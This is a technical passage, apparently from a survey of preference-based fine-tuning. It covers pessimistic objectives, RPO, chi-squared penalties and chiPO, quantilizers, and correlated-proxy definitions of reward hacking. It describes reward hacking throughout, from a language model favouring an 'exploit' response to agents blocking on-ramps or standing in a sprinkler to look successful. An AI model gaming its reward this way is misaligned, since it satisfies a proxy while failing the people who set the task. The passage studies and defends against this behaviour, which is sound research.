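Subtracting v can change the resulting policy, although Zhu and colleagues remark that it does not. It shifts the estimated reward by the same amount for every policy, but v also appears inside the norm. Suppose the (1, 1) response has an estimated advantage of 0.3, with f = 0.5 and λ = 0.01. With v = 0, the penalties are 5.02 for that response and 5.00 for the other, so the algorithm picks the (1, 1) response. With v = (1, 0), the (1, 1) response scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the other scores exactly zero, so the algorithm picks the other. In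 this example, subtracting the baseline raises the amount of evidence needed to depart from it.

Zhan and colleagues extend the idea to reward functions of any form, including neural networks. They subtract the average reward of a whole distribution of responses, so the algorithm chooses the policy that maximises

the minimum, over all reward functions r that fit the data, of J(π; r) − J(π_base; r),

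where J(π; r) is the average of r over responses from π. They recommend taking π_base to be the distribution of the responses on one side of the labelled pairs. A later paper on learning from preferences over sequences of actions, *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps the subtraction and gives the same reason for it.

### Return, regret and improvement

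Worst-case objectives differ in what they subtract from a policy's reward. Worst-case return subtracts nothing, worst-case regret subtracts the highest reward that any policy could earn under the same reward function, and worst-case improvement subtracts the reward of a chosen baseline policy. An unknown constant in the reward function therefore cancels in regret and improvement, but not in return.

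These definitions can select different policies from the same data. The table applies them to the four responses, where the exploit's reward can again be anywhere from 0 to 3. For worst-case return, the plain response is still assumed to be worth 0.4.

| What the algorithm subtracts | Share of excellent | Share of exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (return) | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
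| highest possible reward (regret) | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.33 |
| reward of the reference policy | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| reward of always-plain | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| reward of an even mix of plain and exploit | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| reward of always-exploit | 0% | 100% | 0.0 |

Minimising worst-case regret leads to a randomised policy. If the exploit were worth 3, a policy that never used it would miss 2 points. If it were worth nothing, a policy that always used it would miss 1 point. Using the exploit with probability two thirds limits the expected loss to about 0.67 in both cases.

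When the algorithm maximises worst-case improvement, the trained policy gives the exploit exactly as often as the baseline does. It would do worse than the baseline if it gave the exploit less often and the exploit turned out to be valuable, or if it gave the exploit more often and the exploit turned out to be worthless. So the algorithm improves on the baseline where it has evidence and otherwise copies it. It copies the baseline's rate for the exploit here because the exploit could be either better or worse than the excellent response. If the data had ruled out rewards above 1 for the exploit, the algorithm would have dropped it under every baseline in the table.

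### A guarantee that needs no coverage

Suppose the true reward function r* is among those that the algorithm keeps, and π_base is one of the policies it can choose. The improvement of π_base over itself is zero under every reward function, so its worst-case score is zero. The chosen policy π̂ has the highest score, which must therefore be at least zero. Its improvement under r* can't be lower than its improvement in the worst case, so

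J(π̂) ≥ J(π_base).

This argument uses no coverage coefficient. It holds even if labellers have never seen a response from π_base, provided the algorithm finds the best worst-case score. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this search is computationally hard in general. The inequality holds only on average over prompts, so π̂ may still do worse than π_base on some of them.

In offline reinforcement learning, algorithms learn from a fixed record of past decisions. Researchers use the term safe policy improvement for the goal of learning a policy that performs no worse than a baseline, which is usually the behaviour policy that made the recorded decisions. A hospital or factory with a working procedure, for example, wants assurance that the replacement will not be worse.

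Maximising worst-case return doesn't guarantee a policy at least as good as the current one, even when the data include actual rewards. Suppose the data leave two possibilities. In the first, the current policy earns 4 and a refinement of it earns 5. In the second, the current policy earns 10 and the refinement earns 11. A third policy earns 6 in both. Maximising worst-case return selects the third policy, which is 4 points worse than the current one in the second case. Maximising worst-case improvement over the current policy selects the refinement instead, which is 1 point better in both cases.

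Taking the worst case of this difference is called relative pessimism. Cheng and colleagues used it in 2022 to train policies that remain at least as good as the behaviour policy across a wide range of pessimism levels. Zhan and colleagues call the similarity to their own method superficial, because they subtract a baseline only to deal with the missing constant. The motives differ, but the same short argument establishes a lower bound on performance for both methods.

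The value of that floor depends on how good the baseline is. Improving on always-plain guarantees a true reward of only 0.4, and improving on always-exploit guarantees nothing above 0. In the table, the always-plain baseline still leads to a policy with a true reward of 1.0, because the data show how other responses compare with the plain one. With the always-exploit baseline, the data contain no such comparisons, so the algorithm returns the baseline itself. A mediocre baseline that the data cover well can therefore be more useful than a better one that they cover badly.

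### Liu and colleagues' objective and its theorem

Liu, Lu and colleagues, who use both a subtracted baseline and a reference policy, choose the policy that maximises

the minimum over r of η · [J(π; r) − J(π_base; r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r),

where L(r) is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the N labelled pairs. This replaces the sharp cut-off between reward functions that fit the data and those that don't. Any function may now serve as the worst case, but one that fits badly adds to L(r) and so is less likely to give the minimum. A larger η makes the objective more pessimistic.

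Their theorem uses a coverage coefficient that depends on two policies. Let Δ = r* − r be the error of a reward function r. The coefficient C(π, π_base) is the largest value, over all candidate r, of

(average of Δ over π − average of Δ over π_base) / √(average of (Δ(y₁) − Δ(y₀))² over labelled pairs),

or zero if that is negative. It measures how wrong a reward function can be about π's advantage over π_base while making only small errors on the labelled pairs. With always-excellent as π and the reference policy as π_base, the data need to support a comparison between those two policies. Good data about excellent responses would not be enough if π_base mostly produced exploits.

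If rewards lie between 0 and R, then with high probability and for suitable η and β = 1/√N,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ (√6/4) · (1 + e^R)² · (C(π*, π_base)² + 1) · ι + KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ] / √N.

Here ι grows slowly with the number of distinguishable reward functions. The guarantee is weaker when the data can't be used to compare the comparator with π_base, which makes C large, or when the comparator is far from π_ref, which makes the KL term large.

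The size of the bound depends heavily on its constants. With 60,000 pairs, R = 1, C = 1, only two candidate reward functions and 95% confidence, the part of the bound without the KL term is 0.13. Raising R to 5 increases it to 214, although the shortfall can never exceed 5. Much of that increase occurs because the proof uses a looser limit on the slope of σ than it needs. Using the exact minimum slope would reduce 214 to about 1.4.

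### What the choice of π_base buys

When π* is π_base itself, the coefficient C is zero because the numerator compares a policy with itself. The direct argument works for this objective too. The baseline's improvement over itself is zero whatever r is, so its score is L(r̂) − ηβ · KL(π_base ‖ π_ref), where r̂ is the best-fitting reward function. The trained policy scores at least as much. Its score also can't exceed the value of the objective at r*, since r* is one of the functions in the minimum. Combining these two facts gives

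J(π̂) − J(π_base) ≥ β · [KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_base ‖ π_ref)] − [L(r*) − L(r̂)] / η.

The last term is the statistical error, which depends on how much better the best-fitting function explains the sample than the true function does. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N when η is set as the theorem specifies, and none of the terms involves coverage.

If a developer uses π_ref as π_base, the second KL term disappears. A trained policy that has moved far from π_ref must then have improved by at least β times that distance, minus the statistical error.

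Liu and colleagues instead use the preferred responses as the baseline. They argue that the labelled pairs cover these responses well, since every pair contains one. The preferred responses should also be better on average, though the gain can be small. If labellers compared pairs from the reference policy in the four-response example, the preferred responses would have an average true reward of 0.569, compared with 0.549 for the reference policy. The responses in that example have similar rewards, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that labellers would often choose the worse one in a pair.

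This baseline's KL divergence from π_ref depends on which models generated the responses. If both responses in each pair came from π_ref, no response can be more than twice as common among the preferred ones as under π_ref, so KL(π_base ‖ π_ref) is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If they came from other models, the divergence could be very large. With β = 1/√60,000, a divergence as large as the 456 nats between Ye and colleagues' two Gemma models would lower the guaranteed floor by 1.9, more than the full range of a reward between 0 and 1.

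### From the worst case to an imitation loss

Searching over policies and, for each one, over reward functions is impractical for a language model. Liu and colleagues avoid this by exchanging the order of the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is the exponential tilt π_r, and its penalised reward is β log Z. What remains is to minimise, over reward functions,

η · (β log Z − average of r over π_base) + L(r).

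Rewriting r in terms of its best policy, as DPO does, cancels log Z and, apart from a constant, leaves

ηβ · (average of −log π(y) over responses y from π_base) + the DPO loss.

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss for imitating π_base. It appears because the least favourable reward functions are those that rate π_base's responses highly, and the best policy for such a function gives those responses more probability. The method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), therefore amounts to DPO plus supervised fine-tuning on responses from the baseline. When these are the preferred responses, the fine-tuning term adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes their log-probabilities.

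In an example with three responses, a, b and c, a policy trained with DPO could put half its probability on c, which no labeller had judged. Also training the policy to imitate a, the preferred response, makes a its only answer and raises the true reward from 0.5 to 1.

That success depends on π_base. If the developer instead imitated the reference policy, which gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, then c would keep its 10%. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between a and b, so the imitation term alone determines c's probability. With a very small η, a's probability would approach 90%.

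Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two SFT models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. They set η to 0.005. The win rates in the table come from GPT-4's judgments of answers to 150 held-out prompts.

| Model | Win rate against SFT model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
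|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SFT | – | 7.19 | 5.09 |
| Mistral, DPO | 77.3% | 21.15 | 7.28 |
| Mistral, RPO | 79.0% | 23.28 | 7.38 |
| Gemma, SFT | – | 8.35 | 7.27 |
| Gemma, DPO | 67.3% | 15.36 | 7.69 |
| Gemma, RPO | 71.7% | 15.51 | 7.92 |

RPO did better on every measure, but by small margins. In direct comparisons it beat DPO 56% to 44% on Mistral and 54% to 46% on Gemma. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points. The researchers' own DPO-trained Mistral model scored 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the publicly released DPO model with the same training recipe, a much larger difference than RPO's 2-point gain. They also report that RPO kept the log-probability of preferred responses higher during training. This confirms that the imitation term works as intended, but it is only indirect evidence of less overoptimization.

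### The convexity objection

Exchanging the maximum and the minimum is valid only under certain conditions. The main one is roughly that the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear reward functions satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed design generally don't, because a single network of that design may not be able to reproduce the average of two networks' outputs.

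Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that this can destroy the guarantee. The main part of their counterexample is a prompt with one safe response, worth ½, and two rare ones, one worth 1 and the other 0. The only two candidate reward functions differ in which rare response is worth 1. For n labelled pairs, the reference policy gives the safe response half the time, each rare response with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless fourth response the rest of the time.

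With a thousand pairs split evenly between this prompt and another, there is about a 37% chance that no labeller sees either rare response on this prompt. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well. The original pessimistic objective accounts for both before selecting a policy, and the resulting policy gives mostly safe responses. DPO plus imitation must fix one reward function and return the best policy for it. If it fixes the wrong one, then at β = 0.05 the model gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time on this prompt.

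The set does not contain the average of the two reward functions, which would solve the problem by making both rare responses worth ½, so that the policy had no reason to seek out either. A larger β does not fully solve the problem, because a β large enough to discourage the gamble also keeps the policy too close to π_ref. On the other prompt, this causes a shortfall that shrinks only as 1/log n. Poor coverage of a good policy does not cause the problem, since the safe policy is at most twice as likely as the reference policy to give any particular response.

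The objection applies to the version of the objective that people can run on language models. Liu and colleagues' theorem for the original objective still holds because it doesn't require convexity. The counterexample is artificial, and a very large network may come close enough to averaging its alternatives that the problem is mild. But nobody has proved this for real models, so the theorem doesn't support RPO's results in practice. Huang and colleagues propose a chi-squared penalty that doesn't require convexity.

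### When training discards good behaviour

Pessimism protects against responses that look better than they are. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out in *Sail into the Headwind* that sparse data also make good responses look worse than they are. In what they call Type I reward hacking, a poor response with little data wins a comparison by chance, and training then makes it common. In Type II, a good response with little data loses by chance, and training makes it rare. Such chance results are not unusual, because under the Bradley-Terry model a response that is worse by one point of reward still wins about 27% of the time.

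They prove that both kinds can occur with only three possible responses. In their Type I example, the data cover the best response well, but DPO, SimPO and several related methods still fall short by more than 0.15 with probability at least 10%. In the Type II example, the initial model is already the best policy available, and training lowers its true reward by more than 0.1, again with probability at least 10%. The methods that fail there include DPO with an added term for imitating the preferred responses, whatever the weight of that term.

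Rashidinejad and Tian also propose POWER, a pessimistic method that uses the preferred responses as its baseline but replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term weighted by response length. Its bound therefore doesn't grow with the comparator's distance from π_ref. In place of that distance, the bound has the logarithm of the product of the maximum length and the vocabulary size, which is about 18 for 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. POWER finds the best policy in the Type I example once η is above a small threshold, but it loses more than 0.2 in the Type II example.

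This failure is consistent with the floor that a subtracted baseline provides, because the baseline here is the preferred responses, not the initial model. If the initial model often gives an excellent answer that rarely appears in the data, training it to imitate the preferred responses can make it stop giving that answer. Liu and colleagues mention the initial model's own responses as an alternative baseline. With that baseline, the floor would protect the initial model's average performance, up to statistical error.

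We can calculate how much this helps for a single prompt. If training can set every response's probability freely, each comparison that a response loses can lower its probability by at most 1/(ηN) from its value under π_base. With η = 0.005 and 10,000 comparisons for the prompt, that is 2 percentage points. With only one comparison for the prompt, which is common in preference datasets, the limit is far above 100%, so it gives no protection. Any protection then has to come from what the model learns on other prompts. This baseline also preserves the initial model's bad behaviors wherever the data provide no information about them, as the exploit's share in the earlier table shows.

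Rashidinejad and Tian try to preserve the initial model's behaviour selectively by letting the preference labels change during training. Each label drifts towards the value at which its pair would stop influencing the model. Labels for rare pairs reach that value before the model has changed much, whereas the model learns the preferences in common pairs before their labels reach it. They prove this difference for a simplified version of training.

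They compared the methods on two Llama 3 8B models and two sets of prompts, which gave four settings. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, DPO plus imitation scored below plain DPO in three of them, at worst 19.1 against 22.5, so the small gains Liu and colleagues found do not carry over reliably. POWER beat DPO in all four settings, and changing the labels added another 2.0 to 3.6 points. On GSM8K math problems, DPO and SimPO sometimes made the model considerably worse, while POWER with changing labels maintained or improved its score. This is better evidence that training preserved existing abilities than the chat scores are.

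## Penalties that limit how far any single response can be amplified

A KL penalty depends on the average logarithm of the density ratio, so a policy can make one rare response hundreds of times more likely with only a modest penalty. Pessimistic objectives guard against this, but nobody knows how to optimise them exactly for a language model. Limiting the density ratio itself is a more direct remedy.

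### Picking at random from the best responses

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an early version of this idea called the quantilizer, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q of a baseline distribution. The baseline might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. For a language model, the natural choices are π_ref as the baseline and r̂ as the utility.

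Each response in the top fraction becomes 1/q times likelier than before, apart from one at the boundary that may gain less, and every other response drops to zero. Now let c(y) be any measure of harm that is never negative. Since no probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q,

average of c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average of c under π_ref.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of its baseline, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The developer doesn't need to know what the harm is. In the four-response example, where the exploit has the highest learned reward, quantilizers give these results:

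| q | Exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the reference policy) | 0.1% | 0.549 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.698 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.900 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

At q = 0.1 the quantilizer nearly always gives the excellent response, because that response and the exploit together make up exactly 10% of the reference distribution. A developer wouldn't know this, but even q = 0.01 does far better than any KL-penalised policy in the example.

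No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher learned reward. If a policy made some response more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, and all the harm came from that response, expected harm would rise by more than a factor of 1/q. Any policy with the guarantee must therefore obey the cap on every response. Within that cap, a policy maximizes learned reward by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring responses to the limit first.

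A developer can build an approximate quantilizer without any training by sampling many responses from the reference policy and choosing at random among the top-scoring fraction q. This takes at least 1/q samples per response. Best-of-N sampling also limits the density ratio, to N, but it always picks the top-scoring response.

### What the quantilizer bound assumes

The bound multiplies the baseline's expected harm, so a more harmful baseline gives a weaker guarantee. *When to use quantilization* makes the assumption about the baseline explicit by splitting true value into the stated reward and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k under the baseline, a quantilizer's true value is at least its average stated reward minus k/q. In the example, k is 0.003, and the formula gives exactly the true rewards in the table.

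Developers have to estimate k, which is difficult when the harm is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 responses from the reference policy and find no exploits, they can be 95% confident that the policy's exploit rate is below 0.1%. With q = 0.01, the trained system's exploit rate could still be as high as 10%.

Other assumptions about hidden gains and losses favour other methods. If hidden losses are at most c per action and hidden gains have no limit, a developer can take the action with the highest stated reward and lose at most c. If both are unlimited, only imitating the baseline gives any guarantee. The baseline may look harmless on average because large benefits offset large harms, and a quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. *When to use quantilization* treats unlimited gains and losses as the right model for fully general autonomous tasks, because ordinary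 actions can have complicated effects far in the future. Quantilization therefore suits narrower tasks, in which the baseline already avoids the important mistakes and a moderate improvement on it is enough.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Density ratios multiply across decisions, so if each of ten decisions can become ten times likelier, a particular sequence of them can become ten billion times likelier. The cap therefore has to apply to a language model's whole response rather than to each token, and to an agent's whole task.

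### Penalising the average density ratio

Huang and colleagues get a similar limit from training. They replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which amounts to maximising

(average of r̂ over responses from π) − β · C^π,

where C^π is the single-policy coverage coefficient, or average density ratio, which limits how far errors in the learned reward can mislead the policy. In the usual definition, the chi-squared divergence is C^π − 1.

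Setting the derivative to zero gives the best policy,

π(y) / π_ref(y) = (r̂(y) − λ) / (2β), or zero if that is negative,

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Density ratios now rise in proportion to reward, whereas under a KL penalty they rise exponentially. At β = 0.3 in the example, λ is −0.048 and the exploit's density ratio is 3.048 / 0.6, or about 5. The KL penalty gave it a ratio of 730.

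| β | Exploit, KL | True reward, KL | Exploit, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.587 | 0.2% | 0.568 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 0.194 | 0.5% | 0.614 |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 | 2.5% | 0.822 |
| 0.016 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 | 7.2% | 0.928 |
| 0.002 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 | 50.5% | 0.495 |

The same β isn't equally strict under both penalties, so it is fairer to compare each at its best. Chi-squared reaches 0.928 at β = 0.016, while no value of β takes the KL penalty above about 0.596. The choice of β also matters much less with the chi-squared penalty, which improves on the reference policy for any β above about 0.0022, whereas the KL penalty needs a β above about 0.46. Even with the chi-squared penalty, though, the policy produces only exploits at β = 0.001.

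### From the penalty to χPO

Huang and colleagues wanted a method that, like DPO, trains directly on preference pairs. DPO works because each density ratio reveals a reward, up to a constant. A pure chi-squared penalty breaks this link by setting some probabilities to exactly zero, after which the ratio can't show how bad a response was. They therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps every probability positive. For the best policy under the combined penalty,

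r̂(y) = β · φ(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant, where φ(z) = z + log z.

Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with this link function φ. It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to the interval [−2R, 2R], where R is the range of the true reward. For responses that have become rarer, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves much like DPO. For responses that have become much more common, z dominates. Suppose β is 0.1 and one response has a reward 2 points higher than another whose density ratio is 1. The higher-reward response then has a density ratio of about 18 under the combined penalty and about 485 million under KL alone. In general, the largest ratio is of order 1 + R/β instead of exp(R/β).

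In the counterexample to DPO plus imitation, a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.05 limits the probability of the worthless rare response to about 0.35%, compared with 96% before.

### What the theorem promises

The main theorem about χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the labelled responses come from π_ref and that the set of candidate policies includes the best one under the combined penalty. It also requires differences in implicit reward to stay below some limit V. For n preference pairs, define the statistical error

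ε = V · e^(2R) · √(log(number of candidate policies / δ) / n).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors, every comparator π* satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C^π* · ε + β · C^π* + ε²/β.

The trained policy's own coverage coefficient, C^π̂, does not appear in the bound because the penalty offsets the reward errors that grow with it. Errors in the learned reward can inflate the trained policy's estimated value by roughly ε · √C^π̂, by the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as for other coverage bounds, and the penalty subtracts β · C^π̂. The first quantity exceeds the second by at most ε²/(4β), whatever the value of C^π̂. This limits how much a policy can gain, after the penalty, from reward errors in poorly covered territory. The drawback is the middle term, β · C^π*, which measures how much the penalty holds back a good policy.

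When the comparator is π_ref itself, the coefficient is 1. If the developer also sets β equal to ε, the trained policy falls short of the reference by at most about 3ε. Huang and colleagues mean this bound when they promise a policy never much worse than π_ref, and it again holds only on average over prompts.

What counts as "much worse" depends on ε. With 60,000 pairs, two candidate policies, 95% confidence, R = 1 and V = 2, ε is about 0.12. With R = 5 and V = 10, it exceeds 1,700, although the shortfall can't be more than 5. Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is much better than another, labellers nearly always choose it, so comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

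β is also hard to choose because its ideal value depends on how well the data cover the comparator, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that value from data. A developer can instead set β using only n and the other known quantities, but the error then grows with C^π* rather than its square root. For a comparator with a coefficient of 100, matching the accuracy of the ideal β would take 100 times as many preference pairs.

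The guarantee also fails when people's preferences run in cycles, because no response is then best. A common substitute is the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its toughest rival. Huang and colleagues construct two possible sets of preferences for which the reference policy covers a minimax winner very well, with a density ratio of at most 2. Yet for any algorithm and any amount of data, under one of the two sets some rival beats the trained policy at least 53% of the time on average. This happens because data that cover the winner well may not cover the rivals it has to beat. An iterative version of χPO avoids this failure only if the reference policy also covers a good reply to every policy.

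### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation task, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table gives average win rates over three runs with standard errors.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
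| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With the usual settings of β = 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO are indistinguishable. χPO does better at settings where DPO performs badly, much as in the four-response example. It also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence at the same β. This is good evidence that χPO is more robust, but not that it produces a better model when a developer tunes both methods carefully. The test covers one small model and one task, and even χPO lost more than 8 points after four passes at the larger β.

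### Three limits on a rare event

These methods differ in how common they allow a rare event to become. Let p be the event's probability under the reference policy. A cap of 1/q on density ratios limits its new probability to p/q. For chi-squared, the new probability is the average of the density ratio over reference responses, with the ratio counted as 0 when the event doesn't occur. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this average to √(C^π · p). Under a KL budget, the limit shrinks only logarithmically as p falls.

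A fair comparison sets each limit just loose enough to permit the always-excellent policy from the example. The limits are then 2.31 nats for the KL budget and 10.1 for both C^π and the largest density ratio.

| What the developer limits | p = one in a thousand | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 43% | 20% | 13% |
| C^π | 10% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| largest density ratio | 1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |

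The ratio cap guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1% only if the reference policy produces that event less than about once in 1,000 responses. For the chi-squared limit, the threshold is about once in 100,000, and for the KL budget it is about once in 10¹⁰³. A developer can plausibly check the first threshold by sampling, and perhaps the second, but certainly not the third.

If the learned reward has range R, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty has C^π of at most 1 + R/β, by the same argument that limits KL divergence under a KL penalty, though the penalty doesn't fix C^π in advance. Like average KL, C^π can be low even when the policy changes drastically on a few prompts. A cap on every density ratio limits the change on every prompt.

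### Reward hacking as a comparison with a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at a chi-squared penalty from a different question, namely what counts as reward hacking. A learned or hand-written reward that has nothing to do with the true one was never a reasonable substitute, or proxy, so a bad result from optimising it shouldn't count. Their definition has two parts, both relative to a base policy:

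- A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

In the four-response example, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.90 under the reference policy, yet ordinary training at β = 0.3 lowers true reward from 0.549 to 0.194, which counts as reward hacking. High correlation alone gives little assurance against this. If the exploit's probability were one in a million, the correlation would be 0.9999, and a policy that fully optimised the learned reward would still produce only exploits.

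Changing the base policy can change whether optimising the same learned reward counts as reward hacking. If the base policy gave the exploit more than 3% of the time, with the other responses in their original proportions, the correlation would be negative. The learned reward would then no longer qualify as a proxy, and optimising it could not count as reward hacking, however bad the outcome. A stronger base policy might instead give the excellent response 87.9% of the time, the helpful one 10%, the plain one 2% and the exploit 0.1%. The correlation would then be 0.74 and the base policy's true reward 0.957. The chi-squared policy, with a true reward of 0.822, was a clear success against the original base policy but would count as reward hacking against this one.

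Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on improvement. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence from it. For any policy that never does what the base policy never does,

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The proof standardizes both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain then has variance 1 − r², and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how large its average can be under a new policy.

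Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten this bound by finding the worst true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy. For the chi-squared policy at β = 0.05, the original bound guarantees a gain of 0.198 and the tighter one 0.262, while the actual gain is 0.273. Their method trains the policy against that worst-case reward. Across five environments, they report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, though their method optimises this quantity directly. Neither bound covers actions the reference policy never takes, because the correlation does not constrain the true reward for those actions.

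Both bounds also need a value for r, which is hard to estimate for the same reason that exploits are hard to find. If a sample of reference responses contains no exploits, the learned and true rewards agree perfectly on it, so a developer would estimate r = 1 and conclude from the formula that training needs no penalty. Even with the right r, the bound may be of little use for finding improvements. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy raises both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

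### Why the penalty should cover states as well as actions

When a system acts over many steps, small changes in its choices can lead to very different situations. Suppose a base policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering a bad state it can't leave, and training raises that chance to 1%. The two policies still choose the same action nearly all the time, but after 100 steps the trained policy has about a 63% chance of being in the bad state, compared with about 10% for the base policy.

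Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They prove that, for a broad family of divergences including KL and chi-squared, penalising differences in action probabilities alone can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

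They tested both approaches in five environments:

- In traffic control, the true reward depends on commute times, but the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic can move freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdown decisions.
- In insulin control for diabetes, the true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
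- In RLHF, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.
- In a simple grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between environments.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
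|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five cases. In the insulin case, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy but left glucose levels far outside the healthy range, which is why states need to be tracked.

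Most of chi-squared's advantage outside RLHF comes from tracking states. With a KL penalty on states and actions, the insulin score was −48.9, close to chi-squared's −47.6. In the grid world, though, chi-squared was clearly better, at 9.17 against 6.86. In RLHF, chi-squared's lead of 0.13 over KL is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer who can't observe the true reward would have trouble finding. Chi-squared has a more practical advantage here because it tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

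### Do stronger penalties make training timid?

In the example, the chi-squared penalty reduces reward hacking more than a KL penalty does even when both policies have the same KL divergence from the reference, so the benefit does not come only from keeping the policy close to where it started. At β = 0.05, the chi-squared policy has a KL divergence of 1.07 nats, gives the exploit 2.5% of the time and has a true reward of 0.822. A KL-penalised policy reaches the same divergence at β of about 0.43, but gives the exploit 21% of the time and has a true reward of 0.52. The chi-squared penalty directs more of the change towards responses that the reference policy already gives fairly often.

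The summarisation results also support this, since χPO did at least as well as DPO at the standard settings. In the insulin environment, a policy trained with a chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored close to the −43.4 of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

The objection is much stronger when the goal is a skill that the reference policy rarely shows. If a kind of correct solution appears once in a thousand attempts, a density-ratio cap of 20 lets it rise only to 2%. Raising it to 80% requires a cap of at least 800. As with a KL budget, loosening the limit that far would also allow an equally rare harm to rise to 80%.

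## Reference policies that are updated, reset or dropped during training

Many developers let training go further by updating the reference policy rather than loosening the limit on how far the model may move from it. Each stage of training stays close to its own starting point, but the distance from the original model can keep growing.

Developers update the reference policy in three main ways. A soft update blends a share of the current model's weights into the reference after every training step. A hard update copies the current model into the reference every τ steps. In iterative training, each round uses the previous round's model as both its starting point and its reference, often with new preference data.

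### What several rounds add up to

Suppose the learned reward stays fixed and every round reaches the best policy under its penalty. Write π₀ for the original reference and ∝ for "equal after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one". The first round gives π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β). The second round multiplies π₁ by the same factor, so π₂(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(2r̂(y)/β). After T rounds,

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(T · r̂(y)/β) = π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/(β/T)).

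So T rounds at strength β produce the same policy as one round at strength β/T from the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result. The table applies this result to the four-response example at β = 1, with KL in nats.

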